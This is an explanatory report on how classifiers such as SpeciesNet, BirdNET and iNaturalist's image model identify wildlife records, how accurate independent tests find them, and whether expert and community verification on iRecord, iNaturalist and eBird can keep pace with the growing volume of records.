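# Automated identification and the limits of expert checking in large scientific datasets

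## What does an automated identification pipeline do, and what does an expert add?

Automated identification is the use of trained software, called a classifier, to sort scientific records into categories. A record may be a photograph, a sound clip, a specimen or a signal from an instrument, and in biology the category is usually a species. For each record, the classifier returns one or more candidate names, each with a numerical confidence score. Ecologists turned to classifiers because motion-triggered cameras, sound recorders and phone apps collect far more records than specialists can look at. Snapshot Serengeti, a camera project in Tanzania, relied on volunteers to name the animals in its photographs until there were too many images for them to handle. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that one researcher with a classifier on a laptop now gets through about 11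 million images in days.

In most projects, people still check whether some of the individual records are identified correctly, which is called verification. Projects differ a good deal in how many records people check, which ones, and who checks them. Biochemists who catalogue proteins and astronomers who sort possible supernovae work under similar arrangements, but the fullest evidence of how these arrangements work in practice comes from wildlife recording.

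### One photograph

Suppose a spotted cat walks past a camera in a Colombian forest at night. The field team has already chosen where the camera hangs, which way it points and how easily it is triggered, and no later step can undo those choices. The sensor reacts to a warm moving body, and the camera takes a burst of pictures. Wind-blown leaves and shifting light also trigger it, so many of the frames on the memory card show no animal.

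Most projects remove empty frames with MegaDetector, a free model that finds animals, people and vehicles in camera-trap pictures but does not identify species. It draws a box around each object and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold, and boxes that score below it do not count. Microsoft, where the model originated, gives 0.15 to 0.3 as an example range for animals. *MEWC* (Brook, Buettel and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete pipeline, tried out on Tasmanian wildlife, with a default threshold of 0.20. The ecologist decides which frames count as empty, either by choosing a threshold or by accepting the default. The threshold needs revisiting when the software changes, because scores from MegaDetector version 5 cover a very different range from those of version 4. MEWC moves frames without a detection into a "blank" folder instead of deleting them, so an ecologist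 can check them for missed animals, although the labour saving comes from not checking them.

The pipeline then crops the picture to the box, partly so that the classifier cannot learn the background of a particular site in place of the animal, and passes the crop to the classifier. A widely used one is Google's *SpeciesNet*, which covers 2,498 categories: species, larger groups such as the cat family, and labels such as "blank" and "vehicle". It returns its five highest-scoring labels. A set of fixed rules then combines these with the MegaDetector result to give one final label:

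- A confident detection of a person or vehicle settles the matter, whatever the classifier returned.
- "Blank" becomes the answer if the classifier scores it highly and the detector found next to nothing, or if the classifier's score for "blank" exceeds 0.99.
- If the user has supplied the country, a species on that country's excluded list cannot be the answer. Without the country, the software can return a kangaroo for a photograph taken in England.
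- If no species scores well enough, the label moves up the taxonomic tree to a genus, a family or simply "animal".

The last rule would apply to the spotted cat if the classifier gave 0.45 to ocelot and 0.40 to margay, two small cats that look much alike. Neither species is a safe answer, but both belong to the genus *Leopardus*, which has a combined score of 0.85, so the final label would be the genus. Google tuned these rules mainly to reduce human review, and accepted vaguer labels in exchange for fewer wrong ones. The output file holds the final label, its score and the rule that produced it, alongside the five raw labels from before the country check. An analyst who uses the raw labels by mistake will bring back errors that the check removed, such as the kangaroos.

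Next, somebody on the project may open the picture in reviewing software, see the proposed name, and accept or replace it. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game works this way, using SpeciesNet for a first pass before human verification. The software does not require this review, so the project leader decides whether it happens. MEWC, for example, writes its names into the image files and a spreadsheet, which Brook and colleagues describe as ready for "either expert verification or direct data analysis".

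Finally, the ecologist reduces the pictures to a table, often with a row for each site and a column for each visit. Each cell holds a 1 if the species was recorded and a 0 if it was not. An occupancy model can use this table to estimate the share of sites where the species lives, allowing for visits that missed it. The analyst decides how long a "visit" lasts and how much evidence is needed for a 1. These choices determine how identification errors affect the table. A single picture wrongly identified as the species can turn a 0 into a 1, but a missed picture does no harm if the same cat is correctly identified in another picture from that visit.

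### One sound clip

A sound recorder usually runs on a schedule that the field team sets, so it has no false triggers, but it does record long stretches without the species of interest. Many projects analyse the recordings with BirdNET, a free tool from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology that covers more than 6,000 species, most of them birds. BirdNET cuts the recording into three-second windows, turns each into a spectrogram (a picture of pitch against time) and returns a score for each species. The user can enter the place and time of year to limit the list to species that plausibly occur there. The results leave out any window in which no species passes the threshold, so a separate step to remove empty files isn't strictly necessary, though some projects run a general bird-sound detector first.

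The scores are easy to misread. Wood and Kahl (2024), in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs*, point out that the scores resemble probabilities but have no unit, and that their relation to accuracy differs from species to species. A score of 0.8 for a robin and 0.8 for a bittern may therefore have quite different chances of being right. Researchers can correct this by calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them so that about 90% of the identifications scored 0.9 are right, but they need expert-checked clips to do it.

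To verify a clip, a person replays it, inspects the spectrogram and perhaps listens to the audio just before and after it. The clip then goes into a table of sites and visits, as the photograph does. Pollock, Kitzes and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to fill global shortfalls in biodiversity knowledge*, report that models built on automatically classified bird song gave abundance estimates similar to those from traditional human surveys.

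### Precision and recall

Suppose a recorder in a marsh captures 1,000 clips, and 50 of them contain a bittern. The classifier flags 60 clips as bittern, and 45 of those contain one.

| | Bittern in the clip | No bittern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 15 clips flagged in error are false positives, and the 5 bitterns that the classifier missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged clips that contain the species, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Recall is the share of the species' clips that the classifier found, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The classifier was right on 980 of 1,000 clips, or 98%, but that figure means little because software that never flagged a bittern would score 95%.

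Precision also depends on how common the species is. At a marsh where only 5 clips in 1,000 contain a bittern, the same classifier with the same error rates will find four or five of them and raise about 16 false alarms, so its precision drops to a little over one in five.

Recall also takes more work to measure than precision. An expert can measure precision by listening to the 60 flagged clips, but measuring recall requires searching the other 940 for the five missed bitterns. A random sample of 100 of those clips would more likely than not contain none. This is one reason projects tend to know more about their false positives than about what they missed.

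### Who does the checking

Wildlife recording schemes had to check identifications long before classifiers arrived, because volunteers make mistakes too. Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, reviewed 259 schemes and found the checking method for 142. Experts verified records in 118 of the 142, and participants did so as a community in 24. Another 14 used automated checks, but all of these also used another method for part of their data.

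In the UK, the main example of expert checking is iRecord, a website and app run by the Biological Records Centre. Each national recording scheme (for moths, say, or hoverflies) supplies volunteer experts, and the larger schemes have one for each county. Harvey, in *Sharing data from iRecord to the NBN Atlas*, counts about 1,000 registered verifiers. A new record enters a shared database as "not reviewed". Automatic checks flag it if the species is hard to identify, out of its known range or out of season, using rules that the schemes write. A flag does not count against the record, because a species whose range is shifting will also produce records like these. The new record then goes to the expert for that group and region, and once accepted it can go to the NBN Atlas, the UK's public database of wildlife records.

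"Accepted" records rest on a range of evidence. The Biological Records Centre's *What is verification?* explains that a verifier marks a record "correct" after seeing a photo or specimen. Without either, the verifier marks it "considered correct" if the species, place, date and recorder make it likely. Verifiers can also accept records in bulk, and iRecord warns them that one click will process 51 records or 51,000. An expert has therefore taken responsibility for a verified record but may not have looked at it. The iRecord app suggests names from photographs, but Skinner and Hutchinson's *Image recognition in iRecord* states that the Centre does not use the models to verify any records. The app shows the top three suggestions in red, amber or green bands because users too easily mistake the raw score for the probability that a suggestion is correct.

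iNaturalist, a worldwide platform for photographs and sound recordings of wild organisms, relies on agreement among its users. Its image model comes in before anybody has named the organism: the user uploads a photo and sees a list of similar-looking species or groups. By default, as iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* sets out, the list keeps to those that a second model expects at that location, unless none of them fits. In January 2026 the image model covered 112,613 taxa (species and larger groups), according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), and a taxon enters once it has around 100 photos and 60 observations. The user picks a name, and from then on it counts as that person's identification.

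Other users then add identifications. An observation becomes Research Grade when it has complete data (a date and a place, among other things) and at least two identifications, more than two-thirds of which agree. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, list the passing cases as two out of two, three out of three, three out of four and so on. Two out of three is exactly two-thirds and fails, so one dissenter can keep a record from Research Grade until a third person sides with the majority. The observer's own identification counts, so a single other user can be enough, and iNaturalist gives experts no extra weight. Every week it exports the openly licensed Research Grade records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the main international store of such data. Two people may agree because both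 accepted the same suggestion from the image model, and the rule cannot detect that.

eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's database of bird sightings, has to manage with less evidence, as many of its records are entries on a checklist with no photo or recording. Its first check is a filter that sets, for each region and time of year, the highest count of each species that passes without question. A higher count, or a species not expected there at all, goes to a volunteer reviewer for the region, who reads the notes, looks at any photos and may write to the observer. If the reviewer does not accept the record, it stays on the observer's own list and out of the public data. This uses reviewers' time sparingly, but the filter tests whether a report is plausible, and a common bird mistaken for another common bird is perfectly plausible.

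### What the expert adds

Experts use more than the picture. They weigh the date, the habitat and the known range, often know the recorder, and can ask for another photo or the specimen itself. Lowe, Pocock and Bowler note in *Supporting verification using new technologies* that some species need microscopy or genetic analysis, so certain records will stay unresolved whoever looks at them. An expert can say when a record can't be resolved, and can also recognise a species that is missing from the classifier's list. Until an Australian group retrained it, SpeciesNet had no label for Australia's musky rat-kangaroo, so at best it could assign one to a broader taxonomic group.

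Part of this advantage depends on what information the software receives. SpeciesNet already uses the country, and the Biological Records Centre hopes to bring ecological information into its suggestions. The ability to go back for more evidence looks harder to replace, but it requires someone to ask. Some iRecord moth records now come from automated photography at traps, and the classifier supplies the name. iRecord tells its verifiers that nobody can answer queries about these records, so an expert in doubt can only rename the moth, reject the record or leave it as "plausible".

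### Three jobs under one name

People use "verification" for three jobs, and the records that suit one of them are often wrong for another.

Most verifiers correct single records. A county expert who corrects a misnamed hoverfly improves the dataset by one record and learns very little about the rest. The share of records that experts reject is a poor estimate of the dataset's error rate, because experts do not choose records at random. Most of those whom Lowe and colleagues interviewed gave priority to records with photographs, from experienced recorders, or of distinctive or common species.

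Measuring a dataset's error rate requires an audit sample, drawn at random from all the records, including those nobody doubts. iNaturalist ran an experiment of this kind, and Callaghan and colleagues report that 1% of Research Grade observations were wrong and another 8% were uncertain. If experts check 1,000 records and fix ten, they hardly improve a dataset of millions, but its users then know roughly what error rate to expect.

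Checked records also serve as labels for training the next model. Users of Wildlife Insights, the online platform where SpeciesNet began, have verified labels on some 200 million images, which can be used to train SpeciesNet further. Every year the Biological Records Centre sends accepted photographs to Naturalis, the Dutch institute behind one of its image models. The most useful records for training are likely to be rare species and pictures that the current model gets wrong, so an error rate calculated from them would be far higher than the model's overall rate. Brook and colleagues caution against adding human labels to training data automatically, without quality control. If a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, the next model is trained on that error. Photographs used in training cannot then be used to test the model fairly.

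## Can expert review keep pace with automated identification?

A backlog of unchecked records grows whenever records arrive faster than people review them. A scheme that receives 10,000 records a month and reviews 9,500 adds 500 to its backlog each month, or 6,000 in a year, and few of its users would notice because 95% of records are still reviewed. Classifiers bring in more records from people who could not have named what they photographed, but they also save reviewers time by filtering out material that nobody needs to see.

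### Images and sound

Suppose a camera-trap project collects a million images and a reviewer can check 500 an hour, though real rates vary with the animals and the software. Reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. Often 60–70% of the images are empty, according to Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days*. If software removes these, 300,000 to 400,000 images remain, which would take 600 to 800 hours, or 15 to 20 weeks of full-time work.

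That saves a lot of time, but if the project then buys more cameras and collects three times as many images, the reviewer is back to about a year's work. Daniel Thornton, a wildlife ecologist at Washington State University, told Washington State Magazine that checking a large collection typically takes six to seven months, and sometimes a year, even with a team of undergraduates and a graduate student. In a 2026 study, he and his colleagues skipped human review, and the ecological models for most species came out much the same.

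People have nonetheless reviewed some very large collections. Wildlife Insights users have verified labels on 200 million images, which would take 400,000 hours, or 200 working years, at 500 images an hour. The true figure is probably much lower, because a reviewer can label a burst of near-identical frames at once. Many projects also shared the work.

Sound is harder to check, because listening takes about as long as recording. Reviewing the output of one recorder running day and night would take three people, each listening eight hours a day, every day. Field teams often record for only part of each hour, but twenty recorders that run for ten minutes an hour over 90 days still produce 7,200 hours of sound in total, more than three and a half years of full-time work for one listener.

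With a classifier, the reviewer can listen to only the flagged clips. In the marsh example, the classifier flagged 60 of 1,000 three-second clips as bittern, so this cuts the listening time from 50 minutes to three, or perhaps ten with replays. It saves time partly by skipping the search for false negatives, so the reviewer won't find the five bitterns that the classifier missed.

In large projects, experts cannot review everything that cameras and recorders collect. At most, they can keep up with a share that software selects. On recording platforms such as iRecord and iNaturalist, a person has usually decided that each organism was worth recording, so it is possible for people to look at every record. Data from the platforms are needed to determine whether they do.

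### The queue at iRecord

Lowe and colleagues examined the records on iRecord as of August 2025, then held two online focus groups with volunteer verifiers. Of the records still awaiting verification, 85% were less than a year old, and about half were less than a month old.

These numbers are reassuring. If records had arrived at a steady rate for ten years and nobody had verified any, only about a tenth of the queue would be less than a year old. A queue this young means that verifiers deal with most records fairly soon. The figures look somewhat better in August than they would at other times of year, because August falls in the main recording season for many groups, when a lot of new records arrive at once. The percentages also describe the queue's age and not its length, so the queue could still be slightly longer each summer than the last.

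Delays varied among taxonomic groups, and ten major groups made up more than half of the unverified records. Verifiers generally worked quickly, but for fungi and lichens a large proportion of the verified records had waited more than ten years. Lowe and colleagues put this down to new verifiers, who evidently worked through records submitted before they joined. The longest waits in the study are therefore partly a sign that old records were being cleared.

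They also note a weakness in measuring verification time, which can only be calculated for verified records. A group with no active verifier adds nothing to the figures until a volunteer clears the backlog, when its average rises sharply. Some groups with reasonable average waiting times may also have old records that nobody has checked, and the age of the unverified records is a better guide to those.

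The unverified hoverfly records in the study came from the Channel Islands, which the Hoverfly Recording Scheme does not cover, so hiring more hoverfly verifiers in England would not get those records checked. An expert-run scheme needs a verifier for each combination of taxonomic group and region, and a single vacancy can stop checking for one combination while the rest of the system runs well.

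Verifiers in the focus groups generally considered their workloads manageable. This is good evidence against a general collapse of expert checking, at least in the UK, and it fits the age of the queue. However, the verifiers reported increasing pressure from the number of records, and some schemes rely on a few people. Those who had already given up verifying would probably be less positive, and they are less likely to join a discussion with current volunteers. Even so, the immediate danger in the UK seems to be that a scheme will lose one or two key people, rather than that the number of records will overwhelm all the verifiers.

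### The pile at iNaturalist

iNaturalist works on a much larger scale, and it does not assign records to anybody. The platform's home page, iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists*, gives a total of more than 300 million observations, covering over 550,000 species. By January 2026 more than 4 million accounts had added at least one verifiable observation, according to iNaturalist (2026).

Campbell and colleagues found in 2023 that identification on iNaturalist was keeping pace with observation, thanks to a small group of very active people. Identifiers can keep pace in the sense of confirming a steady share of new records, even as the number of unconfirmed records grows. If other users confirm 60% of new records every year, the remaining 40% will keep accumulating, and faster as uploads increase. A falling share of confirmed records, or longer waits for organisms that are easy to name,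 would be clearer signs of trouble than a growing backlog.

Users began to report the longer waits in 2025. In *Identifications taking longer?*, an August 2025 thread on iNaturalist's forum, one identifier wrote that other people used to name common birds such as the great blue heron within hours, but easy birds were now waiting days or weeks. Another user found in the platform's public statistics that submissions had risen a lot while the number of observations identified by the community had stayed about the same. In *Blog Post Discussion*, a later thread, a user cited roughly 800,000 new observations against 400,000 community identifications, without stating the period. The same user counted 33 million records that had reached genus and still needed identification, including 13 million plants, 11 million insects and 4 million fungi.

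These are users' own counts, and people who have noticed a delay are more likely to join a thread about delays. In *Identifications taking longer?*, an iNaturalist staff member agreed that waits seemed longer, but pointed out that the northern summer draws people outdoors and away from their screens. That could explain why one user saw the number of active users fall from over 490,000 in May to 395,000 in August, although the removal of spam accounts may have caused some of the drop. A real slowdown is plausible, but nobody in the thread compared that summer with earlier ones.

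Better numbers exist for the City Nature Challenge, an annual event in which cities around the world record as much wildlife as they can over a few days. The *CNC 2026 Global Results Infographic* (City Nature Challenge, 2026) reports 3,001,825 observations from 106,354 people, and 27,642 people who made identifications. That is about 109 observations per identifier, and 40% of the observations were Research Grade. Not all of the other 60% are waiting for an expert, since cultivated plants and records with missing data cannot qualify, but the event still creates a great deal of work in a short time.

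A shortage of identifiers is only part of the reason for low shares like this. By one user's count in *Identifications taking longer?*, the share of records from Cochabamba, Bolivia, that reached Research Grade fell from 12% in the 2023 challenge to 7% in 2024 and 4% in 2025. The same user gave 36% for a different event there in 2024. Mostly the same people were available to identify both sets, so the difference is probably due in large part to what observers uploaded. Identifiers who worked on the 2025 challenge complained of very poor photographs, and some alleged cheating.

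Such events may also exhaust the people the platform depends on. After the 2025 challenge, one high-volume identifier wrote in *Identifications taking longer?* that it had become impossible to keep up. This person stopped identifying every local record of a specialist group and now mainly corrects errors in Research Grade records. This is a sensible way for an expert to improve data quality, but observers whose records are unconfirmed get less help. Another identifier regretted spending about two months on the Cochabamba records.

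Delays are very unequal because many identifiers start with the newest records. One user expected a record beyond the first 10, 20 or 50 pages to get a name only by chance, and others in the thread had found perfectly identifiable photographs more than three years old. An observation may get a name within a few days or wait for years, so an average waiting time would describe neither case.

### The people who do most of the identifying

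In December 2025 iNaturalist surveyed users who had made at least 2,000 identifications, and nearly 2,500 replied. Each respondent would have to make 1,200 identifications to give every record from the 2026 City Nature Challenge just one. *iNaturalist in Action* (2026), the WA Naturalists' Club's summary for its members in Western Australia, reports that the most serious difficulty respondents named was poor evidence, such as blurry photographs. They also felt overwhelmed by the volume of records and the shortage of active identifiers, and complained about the time it takes to correct the image model's wrong suggestions.

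The surveyed identifiers still like the work. On a scale from 0 to 10, the most common score for enjoyment was 8, and the most common reason for identifying was to learn and become a better naturalist. Verifiers in the UK similarly told Lowe and colleagues that they were under growing pressure but mostly content. However, both groups consist of people who have stayed, and the 2,000-identification cutoff also leaves out beginners who tried identifying and quickly stopped.

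A user in *Blog Post Discussion* noticed that about 230 respondents a year had joined iNaturalist between 2020 and 2023, but only 150 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. This could mean that the platform is attracting fewer committed identifiers. Another user replied that people need time after joining before they identify seriously. This must explain at least part of the drop, since anyone who joined in 2025 had less than a year to reach 2,000 identifications. Checking how many of those who joined in 2020 had passed 2,000 by the end of 2021 would settle the question.

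Notifications also take up identifiers' time, which several users said the survey had overlooked. Identifiers receive a notice when someone responds to or agrees with their identifications, so the more they identify, the more notices they have to sort through to find the few that need an answer. In *Blog Post Discussion*, one user wrote that iNaturalist loses identifiers because of this. If so, better software for handling notices would increase reviewing capacity without adding experts.

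### Records that a photograph cannot settle

Some records would still need identification no matter how many experts joined. *Identifications taking longer?* gives an example from one Californian county, where a user counted 269,000 records needing identification, more than a third of the county's total. These included 660 records of *Ammopelmatus*, a genus of large flightless insects known as Jerusalem crickets, that had been identified only to genus because most photographs do not show the features that separate the species. The user counted about 13,000 more like them across California.

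Other groups present the same difficulty for different reasons. An identifier of Texas reptiles, who was about three years behind, explained that young *Plestiodon* skinks need good scale counts. Identifying many lichens requires a microscope or a chemical test. In another forum thread, *ID-a-thon Impact*, one user said 99% of lichens need a microscope, but others objected that hundreds are recognisable by sight. In *Community involvement in natural history*, Warburton, Ascher and colleagues (2025) surveyed iNaturalist's leading insect identifiers about why so many insect records cannot reach Research Grade, and proposed an advisory group of entomologists, platform users and others to work on the problem.

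These records inflate the total and also stay in the queue, where one expert after another opens the photograph, sees that it can't be resolved and moves on. iNaturalist lets users mark an identification as good as it can be, which helps clear such records, but somebody has to open each one. The user with the Jerusalem crickets found that this took two clicks per record, which is manageable for 660 records but much less appealing for 13,000.

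The same county had several dozen species with hundreds of unconfirmed records each, and the user could work through the list for one familiar species in under an hour. A single backlog figure therefore combines records that a beginner with a field guide could check, records that need a specimen, and records that need one of a few specialists, and only the last group reflects a shortage of experts.

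### Finding more reviewing time

The most direct remedy is to recruit more people to identify records. iNaturalist's first ID-a-thon began on 15 December 2025 (iNaturalist, 2026) and ran for five weeks, with themes such as plants and winged insects. It was aimed largely at users who had never identified other people's records. In *ID-a-thon Impact*, users relaying iNaturalist's results reported 5,000 new identifiers and a one-third drop in "Unknown" observations, which lack even a broad label such as "plant" or "insect".

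Moving a record from "Unknown" to "insect" doesn't complete the identification, but it puts the record where an insect specialist will find it. One participant added more detailed names to old records, and within minutes or hours somebody with more knowledge had refined them further. Another concentrated on a few very common local plants to clear the bulk of the records and leave harder species to the experts. Beginners can therefore save specialists a good deal of searching, even if they never learn to identify difficult species themselves.

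It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the event. Identifiers in the northern hemisphere spend more time indoors in December and January, and one user had made more than 7,200 identifications since the start of 2026 without taking part. Comparing the total with the previous winter's would not settle this, because iNaturalist grows every year. As a better test, one user suggested comparing the percentage change from the month before the event with the change over the same weeks in earlier years. Others asked how many newcomers would still be identifying after six months, which matters more for the backlog than how many started.

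In February 2024, volunteers working on plants from New England and New York cut the number of records needing identification by 34,766 in 48 hours, by the organiser's count in *2024 New England and New York Plants ID-a-thon* (2024). About 1,100 new plant records came in that weekend. At that rate, new records would replace those the volunteers had cleared in about two months if nobody reviewed anything else, and considerably sooner once arrivals picked up in spring. After the event, the organiser wrote in *And the glorious conclusion* that "we're just not keeping up" and reported that the number of New England plant records already named to species but still unconfirmed had almost doubled in two years.

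Thomas Mesaglio and colleagues recruited 50 experts to go through more than 10,000 iNaturalist plant records from three national parks in Western Australia, one region a week for three weeks. Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* reports that the experts added more than 5,000 Research Grade records, an increase of 250%, and refined over 2,400 broad identifications to species. They also added 183 species to the lists for the three regions. About 7,000 records already had a species name, and 92% of those names were correct, so much of the experts' work was confirming correct names and making vague ones more precise.

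This was a good use of experts. Each had about 200 records to check on average, and specialists who look at one region at a time do not have to keep recalling which species grow there. The identified photographs also serve as references in a state that has about 11,000 native vascular plants and no complete published flora. The identifications may need to change later, though. In the plant genus *Geleznowia*, 28.9% of identifications were wrong, largely because botanists now recognise seven species where they used to recognise one. After a revision like this, old records can need another review even if nobody has uploaded a new photograph.

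The method is hard to scale up. At the same pace, a team of 50 would need about 80 weeks to check the 269,000 records waiting in the Californian county. Many regions do not have 50 available botanists, let alone specialists in flies or fungi. The method works best in regions that matter for conservation and have a manageable number of records and enough experts who know the local species.

Sharing reference material can help existing experts work faster. A commenter on iNaturalist's *One sixth of all named species tallied* had uploaded museum photographs of American paper wasps, and could then quickly identify several species in observations already on the site. iNaturalist's plans for 2026, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Is the iNat directorship taking iNat in the right direction*, also include testing tips to help observers take pictures that others can identify. Since poor evidence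 was the survey respondents' main complaint, better pictures may help them more than another recruitment drive.

Batch verification, in which a verifier accepts many records at once because they all meet some condition, raises the reviewing rate more than any of these measures. Many of the verifiers Lowe and colleagues interviewed had developed their own ways of doing this. An expert might select all records of an unmistakable butterfly that fall within its known range and flight season and come from recorders with a good history, and accept 5,000 of them in a minute. Reviewing those records individually, at ten seconds each, would take almost 14 hours.

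For records like these, opening every photograph would probably uncover very few mistakes, and the time is better spent elsewhere. eBird's filters accept ordinary counts without review for a similar reason. But when each verifier uses a private rule, outsiders can't tell which errors that rule would miss.

The verifiers generally supported software that would flag records and help them prioritize, provided people still oversaw the decisions. Lowe and colleagues suggest a system that combines the photograph, the recorder's experience, the place and the date to estimate how likely each record is to be correct. Such estimates could replace private rules with a written one that others can test, and would let verifiers spend their time on the records that need their attention.

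## How often are the classifiers wrong, and on what?

A project needs to know how often its classifier is wrong, and on which species, to decide which records need a reviewer. Developers publish accuracy figures, but these depend on the test material and on what they counted as an error. Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 gave much lower figures for some of the same classifiers, partly because the material was harder and partly because the scoring was stricter.

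### Camera-trap photographs

Google's developers tested SpeciesNet on camera-trap projects left out of its training data. Birch and Morris report that it found 99.4% of the images that contained animals. It gave a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right. So about 78% of animals received the correct species name. Most of the rest received a vaguer label, such as a genus or family.

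SpeciesNet did worse on 27,678 images from Kenyan savanna, Namibian desert and Malawian woodland. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that it returned the exact species for 53.0% of them, and for only 34.2% in Malawi. When it named a species, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as in the developers' test, but it named one much less often, for only 57% of images. For another 31.7%, the label was correct but vague, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. For 7.8%, it was both vague and wrong, such as the deer family for an African antelope.

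How much the vague labels matter depends on the use. The test was meant for a system that sends alerts to rangers, who gain little from one labelled only "mammal". A project with reviewers can have them check the vaguely labelled images, but here that would mean checking about two-fifths of the collection.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) compared several classifiers on 20,212 hand-checked images from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers upload camera-trap pictures. SpeciesNet gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, for 59.0% of them. The figure rose to 73.4% when Fergus also accepted some broader labels. Most of the increase probably came from rabbits, because SpeciesNet labelled 2,609 images only as "rabbit and hare family". Fergus still counted its 2,264 "deer family" labels as wrong, although roe deer were the most common animal in the set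 and most of those labels were presumably true. Accepting them as well could raise the figure considerably.

Both tests also included a classifier from the tester's own group, and the testers excluded images that this classifier had been trained on. That precaution does not cover SpeciesNet, which Google trained partly on public image collections. Some of its training images may have come from the test sites, in which case its accuracy at new sites would be lower than these figures.

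### Sound recordings

*A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (2026) measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the score threshold is lowered. A perfect classifier scores 1. BirdNET scored 0.16 to 0.23 in North America, Oceania and Europe, 0.13 in Central and South America, and 0.03 to 0.04 in Africa and Asia.

A classifier that scored clips at random would get roughly the share of clips that contain the species, so for a bird in 1% of clips, a score of 0.20 is about twenty times better than chance, not 20% accuracy. But the gap between continents is large, and a threshold that works in Germany may let through mostly errors in Kenya. The best threshold also varied widely between species. The test used a worldwide database of recordings that researchers at CTFC, a Catalan research centre, helped to assemble, partly so that developers could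 build models for species that previously had too little data.

Accuracy can vary a lot even within a small set of sounds. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) describes a classifier that used features from BirdNET to sort 1,216 calls into 24 classes. It correctly identified between 60% and 94% of the calls in each of 23 classes, but only 32% in the other. No recording contributed calls to both the training and the test data. The choice of test protocol had a large effect on the scores.

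Newer versions of BirdNET cover more species. The BirdNET Live app, released in July 2026, recognises 8,927 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, according to the University of Würzburg's *Identify birds offline using AI*. BirdNET can correctly identify only the species on its list, but each species added is also another possible wrong answer for every other bird.

### Photographs from the public

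iNaturalist's image model is harder to put a number on. As a staff explanation in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* sets out, iNaturalist scores the model against Research Grade labels, and scores the Research Grade labels against experts. The first comparison measures how often the model agrees with the community. Some of that agreement is circular, because users can accept the model's own suggestions. Like BirdNET's, the model's raw score is not a probability, and iNaturalist does not display it.

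General-purpose multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer written questions about a photograph. They have no fixed list of species, and a small organisation can use one without training a model of its own. Sembrandopaz, a community organisation in northern Colombia, did this with pictures from camera traps it set up in May 2026. One sequence showed a small mammal that the team could not name. The prompt included the location, Colombia, and a description of the animal's posture, face and tail. ChatGPT proposed *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama and is not known to live in Colombia. An expert identified the animal as *Metachirus myosuros*, a marsupial.

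SpeciesNet's country rule is meant to block answers like this one. Naming a country in a prompt may influence a general-purpose model's answer, but it does not rule out any answer.

Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, followed up the case by testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 Research Grade iNaturalist photographs of species known from Colombia, 2,000 each of amphibians, birds, fishes, mammals and reptiles. Paez Salamanca sampled by genus first and then by species within the genus, so that a few frequently photographed animals would not dominate. The model was told that the animal had been seen in Colombia but was not given the photograph's location or date, and it had to name a family, genus and species every time.

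The classifier named the right species in 948 of the 10,000 pictures, or 9.5%. Accuracy was 18.9% for reptiles, 17.2% for mammals, 4.5% for birds, 4.0% for fishes and 2.6% for amphibians. It rose mainly for species with hundreds or thousands of public photographs and was generally lower for recently described species. Many of the wrong answers for catfishes and cichlids were animals other than fish.

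The 9.5% figure is a poor guide to how often the model would be right about a typical photograph. Picking species through their genera gives rare animals far more weight than they have in the wild, and the prompt did not let the model answer "I don't know" or name only a genus. In a real project, the model could decline to answer or give a broader name, as SpeciesNet does. Some of the photographs may also have been in the model's training data, which OpenAI does not disclose.

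The model's confidence labels would have been little help in deciding when to decline to identify a picture. It marked 8,357 answers as medium confidence, but only 948 of all its answers were right, so at most about 11% of the medium-confidence answers could have been correct. It marked just 154 answers as high confidence, so a project that accepted only those would have to identify more than 98% of the pictures some other way.

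Paez Salamanca found similar patterns with Claude and Gemini, and told Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, that better identification takes more than choosing a different AI application. That is plausible for species with very few photographs, but the repeat tests covered only general-purpose models under the same forced-answer prompt. A specialist classifier given the same pictures, or a newer general-purpose model that could consult a country checklist, might do much better.

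### One accuracy figure and many species

Precision falls as a species gets rarer, as it did for the bitterns, and the drop is severe for very rare species. Suppose a project runs a classifier on 100,000 images. The classifier finds 90% of the images that contain a species and wrongly reports the species in 1% of the images that do not.

| | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with the species | 10% | 0.1% |
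| Images with the species | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct reports | 9,000 | 90 |
| False reports | 900 | 999 |
| Precision | 91% | 8% |
| Share of all images classified correctly | 98.1% | 99.0% |

For the common species, 9,000 of 9,900 reports are right. For the rare one, only 90 of 1,089 are right, although the classifier is equally good at telling images with the species from images without it. Overall accuracy is even slightly higher for the rare species, because nearly all the images are easy ones that don't contain it.

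In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of images that contain the species, then precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is small compared with *f*, *f*(1 − *p*) is much larger than *rp*, and better recall hardly raises precision. If the classifier found all 100 images of the rare species, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. To reach 90% precision, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

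Fergus's test contains a real case of this. Muntjac, a small deer introduced to Britain, appeared in only three of the 20,212 images. One version of Fergus's own classifier labelled 91 images as muntjac and the next version labelled 242, all wrongly. The newer version's false-alarm rate was about 1.2%, close to the figure in the table, so even if it had found all three animals, about 99% of its muntjac records would have been false. The two versions correctly classified 88.8% and 90.6% of all the images.

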